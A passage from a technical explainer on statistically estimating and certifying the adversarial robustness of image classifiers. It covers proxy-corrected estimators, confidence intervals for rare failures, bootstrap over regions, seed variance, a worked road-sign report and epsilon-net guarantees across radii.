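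A poor proxy can make the estimate less precise than using no proxy. If the false alarms in the example rose from 3% to 10% of regions, the standard error would be 1.69 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids this loss of precision by multiplying the proxy's predictions by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 removes the proxy from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the proxy is biased.

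The best weight for the original proxy is about 0.63, which reduces the standard error to 0.99 points. A flag should raise the prediction by 0.63 rather than 1 because about 65% of flagged regions are non-robust, compared with 2% of unflagged ones. With false alarms on 10% of regions, the best weight is about 0.34 and the standard error is 1.18 points, still lower than without the proxy. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the checked regions, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

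Most of the evidence for these gains comes from accuracy testing. In experiments on image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues found that the difference estimator was sometimes much less precise than simple random sampling when it used the model's raw confidence, but never less precise after they adjusted the confidence to match observed accuracy. With that adjustment, it improved precision about as much as proportional allocation with strata based on the same scores, and combining the two methods added almost nothing. The difference estimator is therefore most useful when someone has already drawn a simple random sample.

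The ImageNet results for ProxC give a rough idea of how much a proxy would help in estimating robustness. Compared with the full certificate, ProxC wrongly approved 2.3% of pictures and wrongly rejected 16.2%. Using it as a proxy to estimate the certified share would reduce the variance by 21% with a weight of 1 and by 41% with the best weight. In the latter case, 400 full certificates would give as much precision as about 675 without the proxy. But scoring 10,000 pictures with 51 runs each takes as much computation as 255 full certificates, which cancels nearly all of the gain. A margin that needs only one run per picture would be a better choice, even if it were slightly less accurate.

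Correcting ACE would also remove much of its apparent advantage. Suppose its line puts 10% of characters on the wrong side of the lowest threshold, half of them in each direction. A correction based on 60 splitting runs would have a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, not much lower than the 4.7 points for splitting alone.

### When the proxy fails

The margin doesn't measure how quickly the class scores change around an input. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) shows that the guaranteed radius around an input depends on the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can change nearby. An input with a smaller margin can therefore have a larger guaranteed radius. For example, a margin of 4 that can shrink by up to 20 per unit of distance guarantees a radius of 0.2, while a margin of 2 that can shrink by up to 5 per unit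 guarantees 0.4.

With a cut-off that caught 95% of non-robust pictures, Ngnawé and colleagues' two problem networks gave false alarms on about 83% of robust pictures, compared with 12% to 33% for the other 30 networks. If half of all regions are non-robust, a proxy that catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20% cuts the variance of the difference estimator by about half. With a false-alarm rate of 83%, it increases the variance by 15%. Giving the proxy the best weight would instead reduce the variance by 4%, which is hardly worth the extra work.

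A better proxy is sometimes possible. For the two problem networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network that uses the classifier's internal features to predict the distance to a different answer. This lowered the false-alarm rates from about 83% to 51% and 33%. But it required distance measurements for 5,000 pictures, ten times as many as their method for estimating robust accuracy needed.

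A change in the inputs can invalidate the correction. Suppose the evaluator measures the proxy's errors in summer, when it misses 2% of regions and gives false alarms on 3%, and keeps using the correction of −1 point. In winter, snow raises the misses to 6% while the false alarms stay at 3%. The right correction is now +3 points, so the estimate is 4 points too low. Recomputing the correction from a new random sample of winter regions would make the estimate unbiased again, even with the old proxy. ProxC has the same weakness, and Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating it on a few recent inputs.

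Using the same regions to build the proxy and to measure its errors also causes bias. In the extreme case, a proxy that memorises the results of all 400 checks makes no mistakes on those regions. The correction is then zero, so the evaluator reports the proxy's uncorrected average for the whole population. Similarly, the evaluator cannot use ProxC's calibration pictures to estimate how often it makes false approvals, because the evaluator chose the cut-off to keep that number low on those pictures.

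The simplest remedy is to build the proxy on half of the checked regions and measure its errors on the other half. In the example, that leaves 200 checks for the correction and gives a standard error of 1.58 points, which is worse than using all 400 checks without a proxy. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) instead divides the sample into several parts. For each part, it builds a version of the proxy on the other parts and measures that version's errors on the part left out, so every check helps both to build the proxy and to correct it. In the paper's experiments, this was consistently more precise than splitting the sample once, and the width of the confidence intervals varied less.

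## Reporting the uncertainty of the estimate

Evaluators usually use the standard error of an estimate to calculate a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval covers only the error from testing a sample of the regions instead of all of them. Other errors, such as a wrong operational profile, need separate ranges.

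### What a 95% interval claims

In the made-up population of 10,000 regions, 7.6% are non-robust. If a simple random sample of 400 contains 37 non-robust regions, the usual formula gives an interval of 6.4% to 12.1%. If it contains 25, the interval is 3.9% to 8.6%. Both intervals include the true value. An unlucky sample with only 18 gives an interval of 2.5% to 6.5%, which excludes it.

The 95% describes how often the method's interval would contain the true share over many samples. It is not the probability that the true share lies inside one particular interval, though Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that readers often interpret it that way. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which shares were plausible before the test.

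### When few tests fail

The usual confidence interval is the normal interval, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share of failures and *n* is the number of tests. It works badly when *p̂* is close to zero, because the standard error is calculated from *p̂*. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true share *p* and keeps those for which *p̂* is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* would produce. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

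(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would have a 2.5% chance. The table compares the three intervals for 500 tests.

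| Failures in 500 | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.12% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| 3 | −0.08% to 1.28% | 0.20% to 1.75% | 0.12% to 1.74% |
| 38 | 5.3% to 9.9% | 5.6% to 10.3% | 5.4% to 10.3% |

If the true share is 0.2%, about 37% of samples of 500 contain no failures, and the normal interval misses the true share in all of them. The interval therefore covers the true share about 63% of the time instead of 95%. In simulations with 100 tests and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found coverage of 60% or lower for some combinations of small samples and extreme rates.

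The exact interval is guaranteed to cover the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, whose coverage can fall slightly below 95%. The exact interval is the more cautious choice for a safety claim based on a few failures. With dozens of failures, the choice makes little difference.

After a test with no failures, people usually want only an upper limit. If the true share is *p*, the chance that all *n* regions pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

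upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 500 regions, the limit is 0.6%. (The table gives 0.74% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for errors in each direction.) A perfect result on 500 regions is therefore compatible with one non-robust region in 170. To show with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 regions without a failure.

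### How many regions a one-point margin takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true share is. For a margin of ε and an error chance of δ, it requires

*n* = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 regions are enough for a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence. The inequality applies to any independent results between 0 and 1, so it also works for the average failure probability.

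An evaluator who can guess the share needs fewer tests. For a margin of one percentage point, the normal formula *n* = 1.96²*p*(1 − *p*)/ε² gives about 2,700 tests for a share of 7.6% and 9,600 for a share of 50%. If the evaluator plans for 7.6% and the true share is 20%, the 2,700 tests give a margin of 1.5 points. The reported interval will be wider, so a bad guess makes the result less precise but not misleading.

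### Intervals for weighted samples

If the sample is stratified or unequally weighted, the evaluator first calculates the variance of the estimate with the formula for that design. Anglin then calculates the effective sample size as *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/variance and uses it as *n* in the Wilson formula. When the sample contains only a few independent groups, a further correction widens the interval because the variance estimate is uncertain.

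The interval can still be too narrow if the sample from a heavily weighted stratum happens to contain no failures. In an earlier example, an evaluator wrongly assumed that nearly all large-margin regions were robust and checked only 92 of them. There is a 16% chance that all 92 pass. The formula then adds no uncertainty for that stratum, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3.2%. Since the stratum makes up 80% of the population, the interval could omit up to 2.6 percentage points of the overall failure rate. Reporting the upper limit on the failure rate for such a stratum shows readers this omission.

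### Repeated tests in the same region

When each region receives many random tests, treating all the tests as independent makes the interval too narrow. In the earlier example with 1,000 tests in each of 100 regions, it would be about 18 times too narrow.

The bootstrap avoids this if the evaluator resamples whole regions:

1. Draw 100 regions with replacement from the 100 in the sample, keeping all the tests in each.
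2. Recalculate the estimate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

In a stratified sample, the evaluator should resample within each stratum. If the seeds come in groups, such as frames from the same drive, the evaluator should resample whole drives.

Anglin tested resampling methods on simulated texts grouped by person, just as tests here are grouped by region. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling people gave 95% intervals that covered the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. Both methods included an artificial person with one success and one failure, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every real result is the same. The second method counts the variation within people twice, which probably improved coverage by offsetting the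 error from having so few people. With hundreds of regions, resampling regions alone should be adequate.

### Looking at the results early

All these intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose the evaluator computes a 95% interval after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tests, and plans to stop once the interval lies entirely below a target. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the true value is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single interval. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that an evaluator who stops when the intervals look decisive tends to stop just when one of them is wrong.

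A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the result after each test and stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows an error chance of 6δ/(π²*n*²) after *n* tests. These chances add up to δ over all *n*, and δ is 0.05 here. After 500 tests, the margin is 12.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for an ordinary Hoeffding interval and 2.3 for a normal interval with a share of 7.6%.

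An interval that stays valid when the evaluator can look at the results at any time is much wider than an ordinary one. Planning five looks and using a 99% interval at each keeps the total chance of error within 5%, and makes a normal interval only 31% wider than a single 95% interval. An evaluator with a fixed budget can avoid this extra width too by reading the results only at the end.

### Combining errors across cells

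A different problem arises when the weights of the regions are estimates too. Zhao and colleagues estimate both a weight *ŵᵢ* and a failure probability *p̂ᵢ* for every cell, then combine their variances:

variance = Σ [*p̂ᵢ*² Var(*ŵᵢ*) + *ŵᵢ*² Var(*p̂ᵢ*) + Var(*ŵᵢ*) Var(*p̂ᵢ*)].

The first term in the brackets comes from uncertainty in the weight, the second from uncertainty in the failure probability, and the third from both together. The upper limit is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Its confidence level is 97.5% because the limit is one-sided.

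The published limits for the Siemens example and the other two artificial datasets do not follow from this formula if the column headed "variance" contains variances.

| Dataset | Estimate | Listed "variance" | Published limit | Limit if the column is a standard deviation | Limit if it is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
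| Sparse data | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

All three published limits match, to within rounding, the limits obtained by treating the column's values as standard deviations. This could mean either that the column heading is wrong or that someone forgot to take a square root, but the size of the values suggests that the heading is wrong. In the Siemens example, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 cannot give any cell a weight above 0.000064. Even with only two tests per cell, uncertainty in the failure probabilities then adds at most 0.000064 × 0.0049, or about 0.0000003, to the variance. Uncertainty in the weights adds less. A variance of 0.000004 is more than ten times too large to come from the formula, so the column almost certainly contains standard deviations, and the published limit of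 0.490% agrees with the formula.

The limit is then only 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. This precision depends on treating all the errors as independent, but neighbouring cells have correlated weights. Suppose the failures fill a 10-by-10 block of cells whose weight errors are nearly identical. The errors then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the standard error of the block's total weight is about ten times what the formula gives.

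Correlation can also make the formula overstate the uncertainty. If every cell has a failure probability of 5% and the weights always add up to one, errors in the weights don't affect the total, but the formula still includes them.

Zhao and colleagues defend independence as a first approximation and suggest that Bayesian methods could relax it. Their existing bootstrap offers a simpler way to do so. Each time the evaluator resamples the recorded inputs and refits the density, they can recalculate the whole weighted sum, not just the individual weights. The spread of these sums includes every correlation between the weights. It still misses errors that neighbouring cells share for other reasons, such as when the classifier's vote gives a whole patch of empty cells the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues report no variance for the image datasets.

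### Errors that the interval leaves out

An evaluator can give each of the other errors its own range by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating the estimate.

The evaluator can recompute the estimate with other plausible weights for the operational profile, such as those from a winter log. The evaluator can also count regions that are missing from the frame, or that the local check leaves unresolved, first as robust and then as non-robust. If nobody can estimate the size of a gap in the frame, the report should list the kinds of input that are missing. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, warn that inferring the input distribution from a tiny fraction of all possible inputs can itself cause errors. They also prove that any classifier that takes continuous inputs and gives more than one answer has non-robust points, because its answer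 must change at a boundary. Such a classifier cannot be robust everywhere, but an evaluator can still estimate its non-robust share, since inputs near the boundary may rarely occur in use.

Wrong verdicts by a verifier are harder to allow for. The organisers of the annual verification contest generally don't know the right answers in advance (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagree, a claimed failure counts only if the tool supplies an input on which the network fails. A false proof of robustness can therefore go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

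### Variation between training runs

A number called the random seed controls the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting values. This seed is unrelated to the seed at the centre of a region. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to tell whether pictures of the Martian surface showed frost. Within each set, only the random seed differed. A leading verifier then spent up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test pictures.

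| Dataset and radius | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied less than their robustness scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy. The choice of radius also contributes to this difference. On MNIST, the average share falls by about 30 points when the radius grows by 0.001, so networks that differ only slightly in the radius they can withstand get very different scores.

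Some of the variation between networks could come from using only 100 pictures, which can produce a standard error of up to 5 points. Le and Cao split the pictures into two halves and compared each network's results between the halves. The correlation was at least 96.6% for MNIST, so nearly all of that variation was real, but it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% for Mars frost. At the radius with the lowest correlation, a standard calculation suggests that only about half of the variance comes from real differences between the networks. The standard deviation of those differences is then about 4 points, rather than the observed 5.9. This estimate is rough because there were only ten networks.

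Le and Cao compare these numbers with eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. This is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it does not show that the improvements were due to chance. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for provable robustness may vary much less.

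Seed variation belongs in a report if the claim is about a training method, or if the manufacturer will retrain the network every month. It is irrelevant if the manufacturer has tested the exact network that will go into the car. The ten MNIST networks, tested at a radius of 0.007, give a 95% interval of 54.3% plus or minus about 21 points for the training method's average. Testing more pictures on the same ten networks would barely narrow this interval.

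### How published evaluations choose their images

Many evaluations of certified robustness test a fixed subset of a standard dataset. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This became a convention in later papers. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) used every 100th ImageNet image and every 20th CIFAR-10 image, starting with the first, and *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) used the same intervals.

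With 500 pictures and a result near 50%, the 95% interval is about 4.4 percentage points either way. The 2019 paper does not report this interval, although it controls a much smaller error. It uses an exact confidence limit to keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1% for each picture, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 pictures is at most 0.5.

It also ran the network 100,000 times on each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture and about 15 hours in total. With 10,000 runs per picture, the same computation could have covered about 5,000 pictures and reduced the margin to 1.4 points, but the largest radius that the method can certify would have fallen from about 3.8 to 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 runs per picture, but still only 500 ImageNet pictures.

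A fixed subset is not a random sample. The ImageNet images are ordered by class, as *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) notes, with 50 images per class. Taking every 100th image therefore gives one from every second class and none from the other 500. That paper takes every 50th image, which gives one from each class. Choosing the starting point at random would give every image a known chance of selection. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) drew 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random.

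Fixed subsets help with comparisons because both methods are tested on the same pictures. Suppose one method certifies 50% of 500 pictures and another 53%. If the samples were independent, the margin for the difference would be 6.2 points. If the methods were tested on the same pictures and disagreed on only 7% of them, the margin would be 2.3 points, and the three-point gain would probably be real for pictures of that kind. Calculating this requires the results for each picture, so authors should publish those along with the totals. If researchers reuse a subset for years, however, they may gradually favour methods that happen to suit its 500 pictures.

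Intervals are also missing from work outside certification. In its reporting checklist, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) answers "No" to the question about error bars.

### A worked report

Suppose the 10,000 regions in the made-up population surround photographs of road signs. The evaluator splits 400 checks among the three margin groups using rough guesses of each group's non-robust rate. The evaluator runs an attack on every sampled region, then a complete verifier with a time limit. The verifier leaves seven regions unresolved, and the evaluator counts them as robust in this table's rates and intervals.

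| Margin | Weight | Checks | Non-robust | Unresolved | Non-robust rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 269 | 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 1.3% to 5.3% |
| Medium | 15% | 93 | 17 | 3 | 18.3% | 11.7% to 27.3% |
| Small | 5% | 38 | 24 | 2 | 63.2% | 47.3% to 76.6% |

The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.15 × 18.3% + 0.05 × 63.2%, or 8.0%. Its standard error is 1.06 percentage points, equivalent to that of about 651 equally weighted tests. With that sample size, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 6.1% to 10.3%. Counting the unresolved regions as non-robust raises the estimate to 9.3%, with an interval of 7.3% to 11.8%.

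The evaluator also has weather records, a log of night drives and four retrained networks. The full report could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of regions, weighted by use, with at least one misclassified input within 8 brightness steps |
| Frame | 10,000 regions around photographs drawn at random from a log of snow-free drives |
| Sample | 400 regions, drawn at random within three margin groups; groups and sample size fixed before testing; no early looks |
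| Local check | Attack, then complete verifier: 48 non-robust, 345 robust, 7 unresolved |
| Estimate | 8.0% if the unresolved regions are robust, 9.3% if they are not |
| Sampling error (95%) | 6.1% to 10.3%, or 7.3% to 11.8% with unresolved regions counted as non-robust |
| Missing inputs | Snow-covered signs, about 2% of use: the 8.0% becomes 7.8% if all are robust and 9.8% if none are |
| Other profile | 10.6% with the mix of margins found at night (72% large, 20% medium, 8% small) |
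| Retraining | 6.7% to 11.5% for four networks with other random seeds, tested on the same regions |
| Not measured | False proofs by the verifier; changes other than pixel noise; other radii, which would need a wider band to hold jointly |

The ranges stay separate because only the sampling interval has a known probability. Someone deciding whether to install the network in a car can still combine the ranges that apply. Taking the highest sampling limit, 11.8%, and assuming that every snow-covered sign is non-robust gives 0.98 × 11.8% + 2%, or about 13.6%. This calculation leaves out the retraining range because the car will contain the network that the evaluator tested.

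## Guarantees about untested regions

A manufacturer may want an assurance about signs that its cars have yet to photograph, and the upper limit for a test without failures provides one. If 459 random regions all pass, the evaluator can say with 99% confidence that less than 1% of all regions, tested and untested, are non-robust. The evaluator cannot tell from the sample which regions are non-robust, and cannot prove from any sample that every region is robust.

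This reasoning works for a single radius chosen before testing. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) extended it to every radius at once.

### A radius and a confidence for each input

Blohm and colleagues plot each input as a point, with the network's confidence in its answer on the horizontal axis and the input's robustness radius on the vertical axis. The network calculates its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, from its class scores. The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, as measured by a local check.

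For a radius *r* and a confidence level *c*, a counterexample is an input whose confidence is at least *c* and whose radius is below *r*. On the chart, counterexamples lie below and to the right of the point (*c*, *r*).

The chart includes confidence to separate out the boundaries between classes, where no network is robust. The top two scores are equal at a boundary, so the confidence there is at most 50%. A network could therefore be robust at every input where its confidence is, say, 90% or more.

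As Brau and colleagues note about certification in general, a large radius means that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Why the sample size does not depend on the number of pixels

An epsilon-net is a finite set of points that includes at least one point from every corner whose probability is at least ε. If the net contains no counterexample for some *r* and *c*, the corner for those values must have a probability below ε.

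A large enough random sample is very likely to be an epsilon-net. This is hard to prove because the chart has infinitely many corners, so we can't simply add up the chances of missing each one. But corners are simple shapes, and they can differ only in limited ways on a finite set of points. Among any three points, a corner that contains both the one with the lowest confidence and the one with the largest radius must contain all three. Corners can separate two suitably placed points in every possible way, but they can't do this for any three points, so their VC dimension is 2.

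The proof imagines a second random sample of the same size, *s*:

1. Suppose the first sample misses a corner with a probability of at least ε. The second sample will probably have at least ε*s*/2 points in it.
2. Pool the 2*s* points and split them at random into two halves. The chance that all the points in that corner land in the second half is at most 2^(−ε*s*/2).
3. Because the VC dimension is 2, corners can pick out at most (2*s*)² different subsets of the pooled points. The total chance of missing any such corner is therefore at most about (2*s*)² × 2^(−ε*s*/2).

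Setting this equal to an acceptable error chance δ gives

*s* ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2*s*)),

apart from a correction that is negligible here. Since *s* appears on both sides, Blohm and colleagues solve for it numerically. The formula does not include the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network, because the proof uses only the two-dimensional chart. A larger network still makes each local check slower.

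### From a rare counterexample to a reliable answer

So far the guarantee limits the chance that an input is both confident and fragile. This chance can be small because few inputs reach the confidence level. If only one input in a million has a confidence above 99.99%, the chance of a counterexample at that level is at most one in a million, even if every such input is fragile.

Someone who sees a confident answer needs to know how often such answers are fragile. This rate is the probability that an input gets a confident but fragile answer, divided by the probability that it gets a confident one. Blohm and colleagues therefore consider only confidence levels that at least a share *p*_min of inputs reach, and divide ε by *p*_min.

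Their theorem applies to a sample of independent inputs from the operational profile. With a chance of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every radius *r* and every confidence level *c* up to a cut-off. If the sample contains no counterexample for *r* and *c*, then among inputs with a confidence of at least *c*,

share with a radius below *r* < ε/*p*_min.

Half of δ covers the chance that the sample is not an epsilon-net, and the other half the chance that fewer than *p*_min of all inputs reach the cut-off. To allow for the second risk, the cut-off is slightly lower than an estimate from the sample alone would be. With *p*_min = 1% and about a million inputs, roughly 1.3% of the sample lies above the cut-off.

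This theorem limits how often an unlucky sample can occur, whereas the ProxC limit from Zargarbashi and colleagues is an average over calibration sets. The theorem is also stricter for confidence levels that many inputs reach. If half of all inputs reach *c*, the divisor is 0.5 instead of 0.01.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a radius at which the sample contains a counterexample. In the made-up population, 7.6% of regions are non-robust, so a million random regions would contain about 76,000 failures. To apply the theorem, the evaluator would have to reduce the radius until no failures were left. Nearly all confident inputs can withstand the resulting radius, but it may be too small to be useful. An evaluator who wants to know what share of inputs can withstand 8 brightness steps should use an ordinary confidence interval.

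### What the extra samples buy

Blohm and colleagues used two sets of parameters, with a larger ε for the slower local check.

| | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| *p*_min | 1% | 5% |
| Limit for confident inputs (ε/*p*_min) | 1% | 5% |
| Error chance δ | 1% | 1% |
| Inputs needed for all radii and confidence levels | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Inputs needed for one radius and level fixed in advance | about 53,000 | about 2,100 |

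The last row comes from the formula ln(2/δ)/ε, which again leaves half of δ for the confidence cut-off. Covering all radii and levels takes 15 to 19 times as many inputs, but it lets the evaluator choose the radius after seeing the results. With a radius fixed in advance, a single counterexample defeats the claim, and lowering the radius to exclude it would invalidate the 99% confidence. With an epsilon-net, the evaluator can find the smallest radius among the sampled inputs at or above each confidence level and report all these radii as a step function that rises with the level.

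The guarantee for the whole staircase is weaker than for one step. The chance that a new input falls below the staircase's height at that input's confidence is less than ε times the number of steps. The staircases in the experiments had 3 to 60 steps, so with the attack settings this chance was always below 0.6%.

Much of the extra sampling is needed because the proof is general. An evaluator could instead fix 1,000 radii and 1,000 confidence levels in advance. Adding up the chances of missing each of the million combinations then gives a required sample of about 191,000, less than a fifth of 989,534.

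For a single combination, the evaluator needs far fewer than 53,000 local checks. Measuring the network's confidence on an input takes one run, so the evaluator can discard inputs below the level and run the local check only on the rest. If 459 inputs that reach the level all pass, the 1% limit holds with 99% confidence. When only 1% of inputs reach the level, finding those 459 takes about 46,000 runs, far less computation than 53,000 local checks.

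### What the experiments found

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four designs with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. For each design, they trained five networks normally and five with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They then ran the procedure three to five times for each combination of network and local check, for a total of 230 runs.

The attack changed each picture in many small steps until the answer changed. It can miss a closer failure, so a guarantee based on it covers only the distance at which this attack succeeds. The verifier, auto_LiRPA, searched for a radius it could prove safe. That radius can be smaller than the true radius but not larger, so a guarantee based on it also holds for the true radius.

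Blohm and colleagues compared each result with 10,000 test pictures not used in training or sampling. They counted a run as consistent with the guarantee if the test pictures stayed within both the limit for confident inputs and the limit for the staircase.

| Network and data | Local check | Consistent runs, normal training | Consistent runs, TRADES | Longest average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
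| Small network, MNIST | Verifier | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 8 minutes |
| ConvBig, MNIST | Verifier | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 4.1 hours |
| Small network, MNIST | Attack | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 | Under 1 minute |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Attack | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 2.2 hours |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Attack | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 5.1 hours |

In total, 211 of the 230 runs were consistent. The method also handled far larger networks than formal proofs of global robustness can. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) presents one such proof method, but Blohm and colleagues say such methods work only for networks with hundreds of parameters.

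The 19 inconsistent runs make up 8% of the total, although the theorem allows only a 1% chance of error per run. Some of the inconsistencies may be due to chance in the test set. Only about 130 of the 10,000 test pictures lie above the highest cut-off in the attack runs, so two fragile ones are enough to exceed a 1% limit. With so few pictures, a consistent run is also only weak evidence for the guarantee.

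Blohm and colleagues also noticed that five of the six inconsistent runs for the small MNIST network came from the same batch of held-out pictures, and that ResNet20 showed a similar pattern. Leaving out both groups reduces the count to 5 in 180, or 2.8%. But this also leaves out the sixth run, which came from a different batch. The clustering also points to a problem with the sampling.

### A million images from ten thousand pictures

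The 989,534 images for each dataset were noisy copies of a much smaller set of pictures, so they were not independent. Blohm and colleagues held back a fifth of each training set (12,000 digits for MNIST and 10,000 photographs for CIFAR-10), drew from these at random, and added noise with a standard deviation of about 8 brightness steps. On average, each MNIST digit appeared about 82 times and each CIFAR-10 photograph about 99 times.

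When a sample consists of noisy copies of seed pictures, the theorem holds exactly for further noisy copies of the same pictures, but not necessarily for new pictures. Suppose a network is fragile only on one unusual kind of picture that makes up 0.01% of its inputs in use. A sample of 989,534 independent pictures would almost certainly include some of that kind, with about 99 expected. With 10,000 seeds, there is a 37% chance that none are of that kind, and more noisy copies of the other pictures would not reveal the fault.

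With 10,000 independent seeds and no copies, the sample-size formula supports an ε of about 0.72%, not 0.01%. Dividing that ε by a *p*_min of 1% gives a limit of 72%, which is almost useless. For confidence levels that half of all inputs reach, the limit would be 1.4%, which is more useful.

The guarantee weakens less for the verifier runs, because they used only 31,635 images from 12,000 digits. Those digits alone would support a limit of about 12% instead of 5%. The verifier runs also had fewer inconsistencies (2 in 80, compared with 17 in 150 for the attack), although differences in the networks and limits could also explain that. One batch produced a cluster of inconsistent runs, which would be expected if the number of seeds were the real constraint, because every run on that batch used the same images.

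### Correcting for the wrong distribution

Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that noisy copies may not represent the true distribution, and they prove a correction for this kind of mismatch. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Counterexamples could then be more common than in the sampled distribution by up to Λ, and confident inputs could be rarer by up to Λ. The limit becomes

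(ε + Λ)/(*p*_min − Λ).

| Mismatch Λ | Limit with the attack settings | Limit with the verifier settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5% | No guarantee | 17% |
| 2% | No guarantee | 75% |

If snow-covered signs make up 2% of use and the sampling frame leaves them out, the mismatch is exactly 2%. With the attack settings, this removes the guarantee completely. A claim about all inputs, without the confidence condition, is much less sensitive to the mismatch, with a limit of ε + Λ, or about 2% here.

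For the noisy copies, Λ is close to 100%, so the correction gives no guarantee. Even when two CIFAR-10 photographs differ by little more than one brightness step in every colour value, their noisy versions overlap by less than 0.01%. Noisy copies of 10,000 known photographs therefore almost never coincide with noisy copies of a new one. *Limit Distributions for Smooth Total Variation and χ²-Divergence in High Dimensions* (2020) shows that this kind of mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of original observations, so extra noisy copies do not reduce it.

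This calculation is very pessimistic. The proof only requires that the two distributions give similar probabilities to corners of the chart, and new photographs may have much the same mix of radii and confidences as the old ones. The 211 consistent runs suggest that they usually do. But this is an experimental finding on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the theorem does not guarantee it for other data. An evaluator who wants the full guarantee has to collect independent operational inputs.

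### Earlier guarantees for a whole population

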